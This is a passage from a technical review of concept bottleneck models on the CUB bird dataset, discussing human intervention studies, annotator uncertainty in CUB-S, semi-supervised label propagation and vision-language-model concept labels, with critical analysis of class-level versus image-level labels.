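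This is closer to describing the individual bird, but the labels may not come from people. A model probably produced them, because the paper applies the same procedure to ImageNet, a large, general photograph collection with no comparable set of human concept labels. The main test also adds evidence only for concepts that are present. If the model wrongly predicted black underparts for a pale tern, the program could raise the score for white but would not directly lower the score for black.

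A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that clearly had real people correct concept predictions on CUB. Two studies observed people using CBMs, but for other tasks or in other settings.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment, in which 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten SkinCon images. A CBM offered a second opinion, and the clinicians could move a slider for each concept and see whether the model's diagnosis changed. Seven clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes, of which only 14 altered the diagnosis. The changes mostly made the concepts more accurate, but they did not generally improve the model's diagnoses. Clinicians who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. The study was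 too small to detect a moderate benefit.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a CBM. The concepts described the cards on the table, such as the total value of the player's hand, and the class was the best move. Of the 52 players who had sliders for changing the concept values, 23 used them. Their changes tended to worsen the advice of a model that was right 98.9% of the time. The changes improved the advice of a deliberately weakened model or left it about as accurate.

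Among players with the weakened model and no saliency maps, those who used the sliders chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who had sliders but did not use them. Players decided for themselves whether to use the sliders, so this gap may reflect differences between the players. Across all players who had sliders, the difference between users and non-users was not statistically significant.

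The researchers conclude that people and models use concepts differently when making a decision. Another reason for the weak results is that many of the changes were not meant as corrections. By the researchers' classification, about half of the clinicians' changes and two-thirds of the players' were experiments to see how the model would respond, which a simulated user never does. Both tasks had separate concept labels for each image, so voting can't explain the results. Replacing CUB's class labels with better image labels would therefore not be enough to make the simulation realistic. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) reports that uncertainty in people's answers also has a large effect on the outcome.

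The second user study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), examines when people choose to intervene. Participants were much less likely to change a concept when the model had predicted it correctly (odds ratio 0.19), so they could often tell when something needed correcting. But the regression results imply that a typical participant intervened in only about 12% of trials with a concept error, and in about 3% of trials without one. Among participants who used the controls at least once, the figures were about 35% and 10%.

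## Studies of human annotators and of graded labels

CUB's class labels and image labels are all zeros and ones, although the crowdworkers who annotated the images were often unsure. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins and colleagues tried to record that doubt in more detail by asking people to give a probability for each possible answer. They released the results as a dataset called CUB-S and tested how models respond when a person's corrections are uncertain.

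### How people labelled CUB-S

The researchers recruited 89 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Each person labelled two photographs from CUB's test set for all 28 attribute groups, such as wing colour or bill shape, which gives 89 × 2 × 28 = 4,984 answers. For each group, participants saw the photograph and all the options, selected the plausible ones, and gave each a probability from 0 to 100 by dragging a bar. Someone shown a dim picture of a tern could give 70 to a black wing and 30 to a grey one.

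The paper does not give the number of different photographs, but it must be below 178 because several people labelled some of the same pictures. About half were photographs that both CBMs and CEMs had misclassified in all four training runs, so the sample is probably harder than CUB as a whole.

### What the annotators reported

Some concepts were much easier to label than others. Participants nearly always gave the eye-colour options a total of about 100, as they should if a bird has one eye colour and they are sure of it. The totals varied more for size and the colour of the upperparts. For colours, a total above 100 isn't necessarily a mistake, since a bird's back can be both black and white. People who labelled the same photograph often disagreed, especially about wing shape and wing pattern. Participants rarely chose "buff", even for birds that were buff.

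The most common probabilities were 0 and 100, which suggests that people rounded to save effort. Answers also peaked at 50, the bar's default position, so some of those may come from people who didn't move it.

Collins and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how well stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. They put answers with similar probabilities into bins and calculated

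expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in bin b) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|.

Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, helped by the many rare options, such as purple, that were easy to give a probability of zero. A few were very poorly calibrated. On average, people set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, which looks like overconfidence.

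Within-class variation could produce the same pattern, because the researchers took the correct answers from the original CUB annotations, averaged over all birds of the species. Suppose 70% of a species' birds have black underparts, and a participant sees every bird clearly and never makes a mistake. She answers 100 for a dark bird and 0 for a pale one, but the reference value for both is 70, so her first answer seems overconfident and her second seems much too low. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the species averages are not definitive. They found real mistakes when they checked answers by hand, so some of the overconfidence may be real, but the calibration figures can't show how much.

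Participants also gave a substantial share of their probability to attributes that Koh and colleagues had filtered out to produce the usual list of 112 concepts. Collins and colleagues warn that this filter may remove important information about what is in the picture. It also limits what users can correct, since they cannot specify in a standard CBM that a scarlet tanager is red.

### What a graded label preserves

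A graded, or soft, label is a number between 0 and 1. It can describe a species or a single photograph, and that distinction matters more than whether the label is graded. *VL-Taboo* (2022), a study of image-and-text models, points out that CUB provides both kinds of information. The dataset includes annotators' labels and certainty scores for single photographs, as well as the probability of finding each attribute in an image of each species.

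The table shows the possible labels for "black underparts" in a species where 70% of the birds have them. The annotator's answers are invented.

| Label | Dark bird in full view | Pale bird in full view | Bird with its underparts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard class label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Class share | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One annotator's confidence | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The class share preserves the fact that the species varies, which the hard class label hides. If we score each label by its squared distance from the truth, the hard label has an average error of 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, and the class share has

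0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

No single number for the whole species has a smaller error than the class share. But the class share gives every bird of the species the same value, so it does no more than hard class labels to train a concept predictor to use the belly. Once the species is clear, the predictor's best score is 0.7 for dark and pale birds alike. Rounding that score always gives "present", the same as the hard label.

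A class share of 0.7 is also ambiguous, since it could mean that 70% of the birds have the concept, or that they all do but the part is visible in only 70% of the photographs.

Only the annotator's confidence distinguishes the pale bird from the dark one, but it also reflects that person's mistakes and habits. A value of 0.5 could mean that the part was hidden, the picture was blurred or the annotator didn't know the word. Saralajew and colleagues used certainty weights based on similar information, but these leave each label at 0 or 1 and change how much it counts in training.

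### From "probably" to a probability

CUB's original certainty scores are words, so a researcher who wants graded labels has to choose numbers for them. Collins and colleagues tried several values for "probably" and found that the choice could greatly change how well corrections worked on a CEM.

They also had to decide which options the annotator was unsure about. Suppose an annotator marks a wing as black, out of six possible colours, and is "probably" sure. If "probably" means 0.7 and the doubt applies to every option, black gets 0.7 and the other five colours get 0.3 each, which adds up to 2.2, as if the wing had more than two colours. If the annotator was unsure only between black and grey, black should get 0.7, grey 0.3 and the other four colours 0. Spreading the doubt over every option made corrections substantially less useful, probably because it made annotators seem less sure than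 they were. For CUB-S, annotators gave each probability directly, which avoids this guesswork.

### Corrections from uncertain people

Corrections with the CUB-S answers were much less effective than standard simulations would suggest. Collins and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which concept to correct next. One chose at random, and the other, called Skyline, tried every remaining concept and picked the one that most increased the probability of the true species. Nobody could use Skyline in practice, because it needs the species and the person's answers in advance, but it shows roughly how much the answers could help.

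Skyline's first choices improved the CEM quickly, so some of the answers contained useful information. Its last choices, which often included upperparts colour, reduced accuracy. A person's uncertain answer can therefore be worse for the model than no answer. CBMs handled uncertain answers less well than CEMs did.

Corrections worked much better when the values were averages for the whole species than when they came from one annotator. Averaging removes individual mistakes, but it also gives the model more information about the species, since two species with the same 112 binary labels can still have different averages. The better result is therefore weak evidence that species averages describe the bird in the picture more accurately.

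Uncertainty can matter more at test time or in training, depending on the dataset. On the CheXpert chest x-rays, where some concepts are marked "uncertain", Collins and colleagues found that the number they substituted for "uncertain" during test-time corrections had a large effect, while the number they used in training had very little. When they used 0 at test time, the model couldn't distinguish "uncertain" from "absent", and corrections helped less. But only 5% of the labels were uncertain, which limits how much effect their value in training could have.

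On CUB, CEMs trained on graded labels were better at handling uncertain corrections based on CUB's certainty scores, and training on class shares helped even when the corrections came from individual annotators. With the CUB-S answers, this kind of training reduced the problem but did not solve it. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, moderately uncertain training labels made the model more robust but very uncertain ones made it worse, which suggests a limit to this approach.

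### Models that report uncertainty

Another approach is to have the model output its uncertainty, which should ideally rise when a part is hidden. In 2023, Kim, Jung and colleagues proposed a probabilistic CBM for this kind of purpose, which adds an uncertainty measure to the concept predictions. Earlier masking tests found that hiding the relevant part barely changed such a model's concept accuracy, but accuracy doesn't show whether the model became less certain.

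Training on class-level concept labels does little to make a probabilistic model uncertain about a hidden part, because the model can predict those labels from the species alone. To learn when a leg is hidden, the model needs training labels that differ between visible and hidden legs, such as the annotators' certainty scores.

The same problem affects calibration tests. In the theory section's example, a score of 0.95 for black underparts is perfectly calibrated to the class label but badly wrong for a tern whose white belly is clearly visible.

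### Spreading labels from a few photographs

Image labels would be more practical if people had to label only a small part of a dataset. In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) start with a few labelled photographs and give each unlabelled one a weighted average of the labels of the most similar labelled photographs. They then estimate a second set of labels by comparing each concept's learned vector with different regions of the picture, and train the model to make the two sets agree.

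Their model reached 90.9% concept accuracy with concept labels for a tenth of the CUB training photographs, while a CBM and a CEM trained on all the labels reached 94.0% and 96.4%. It still reached 89.0% with one labelled photograph per species. These scores almost certainly measure agreement with class-level labels, because models trained and tested on CUB's image-level labels score far lower.

If all photographs of a species share the same concept labels, a much simpler solution is to take one labelled photograph per species and copy its labels to the others. This would label the training set perfectly, because the method assumes that the species of every training photograph is known. The CUB result doesn't show that the method can recover labels that differ between birds of one species.

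Hu and colleagues also used two medical datasets, which are a better test because each image has its own labels. With a tenth of the labels, concept accuracy was 73.7% on the Seven-Point skin lesions and 94.0% on white blood cells, compared with 77.2% and 95.3% for the best fully supervised models. But on blood cells the method reached 91.5% with only one labelled image for each of the five cell types. A model can't learn much from five images about how cells of the same type differ, so most of that accuracy probably comes from learning what is typical of each type.

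Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, spread the labels with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the value at a new point from nearby labelled points and is less certain further from them. Here each point is a photograph, and a pretrained image model places similar photographs close together. The researchers started with 40 labelled photographs and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340, or 7% of the training set. In the later rounds, they asked for labels only for the concepts the model was least certain about.

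The table compares their model, VH-CBM, with others on CUB. Its F1 score gives the "present" and "absent" classes equal weight, unlike the F1 used in the earlier estimate of how many labels are "present".

| Model | Photographs with human concept labels | Concept F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 100% | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| CBM | 7% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| VH-CBM, using CLIP | 7% | 0.82 | 0.02 |
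| VH-CBM, using DINO | 7% | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| VLG-CBM | None | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Label-free CBM | None | 0.48 | 0.21 |

VH-CBM with DINO, a strong general image model, beats the CBM trained on every label, though part of the gain may come from DINO itself. The scores again seem to rely on class labels, since Debole and colleagues report that 20% of the concept labels are "present". This matches the earlier estimate for class labels rather than the 25% for image labels. A random sample of 340 photographs would include at least one from about 83% of the species, so the labelled sample already covers most of the table.

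The method could still be useful for real image labels. A Gaussian process can copy a label from one photograph to others that look like it, so pale terns would be labeled from pale terns and dark terns from dark ones. This would work only if the image model groups birds by plumage as well as by species. Testing this would require training and scoring the method on image labels.

### Labels from vision-language models

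Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can produce concept labels without human annotation. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to get them. A researcher can measure how closely an image matches a description such as "black wing", run a detector that searches the image for the described object, or ask the model a yes-or-no question.

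An earlier study by Debole and others, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), measured the quality of all three kinds of label. Precision is the share of the model's "present" labels that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's "present" labels that the model reproduces. Both are averages over concepts.

| Source of CUB labels | Method | Precision | Recall |
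|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Similarity to a description | 53% | 58% |
| LLaVA | Yes-or-no questions | 92% | 66% |
| Grounding DINO | Object detection | 97% | 90% |

The Grounding DINO figures seem too high. In the earlier comparison with the class labels, CUB's annotators had a precision of about 54% and a recall of about 68%, although this comparison is rough because their figures pool all concepts. A detector that uses only the photograph should not match the class labels so much better than a person looking at it. The same detector had a precision of only 18% on computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes, although the researchers suggest that such pictures are unlike its training data.

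The species name may have contributed to the detector's high precision, since VLG-CBM uses the detector only on images of the classes assigned to each concept. If those assignments came from the class labels, nearly every detection would match them. The detector's labels would then mostly repeat the species table, and high precision would be weak evidence that the detector can recognize the concepts in images.

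*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a much worse result for CLIP, with a concept accuracy of 24.4% on all 312 CUB attributes, even though a classifier using CLIP's concept scores identified 75.8% of the birds. Always answering "absent" would match more than 80% of the labels, so either CLIP marked most concepts as present or the researchers calculated accuracy differently. They also found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts.

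Adding a few human-labelled images per class raised concept accuracy to 63.5%. However, part of the method's training loss favours similar concept scores for images of the same class. This helps when the reference is a class label, but it pushes a pale tern's scores towards those of a dark tern in the same class. The method therefore still assumes that birds of one class look alike, which is the assumption that made class labels wrong for unusual birds.

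Newer models may be better labellers. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, found that large vision-language models are relatively better at perceiving visual features than at naming fine-grained categories such as species. This is encouraging because a model that can't name the species can't easily answer with that species' typical concepts. They also found that misleading language can override what the image shows. Researchers who want labels for the individual bird should therefore avoid naming the species in the question, because "black tern" alone may prompt the answer "black underparts".

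### Repeated labels for the same photograph

As the theory section explained, separating annotator error from within-class variation takes two or three independent labels for each photograph.

Each photograph in CUB-S also has a label from the original CUB annotator, so comparing the two labels would give a rough overall error rate. But CUB-S has at most 178 photographs for 200 species, too few to show how much birds vary within a species. It also over-represents difficult photographs, and its annotators gave their answers in a different form from the original CUB annotators. Larger sets of repeated CUB labels may exist, but none of the CBM studies discussed here uses one.

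Collecting labels from two more people would be fairly cheap. At the 0.7 seconds per concept that Shin and colleagues calculated, they could each label all 112 concepts in all 11,788 photographs in about 510 hours combined. At the CUB-S pay rate of $9 to $10 an hour, the wages would come to about $5,000. Asking for probabilities would take longer, and an expert would still need to check a sample for mistakes that most crowdworkers share.
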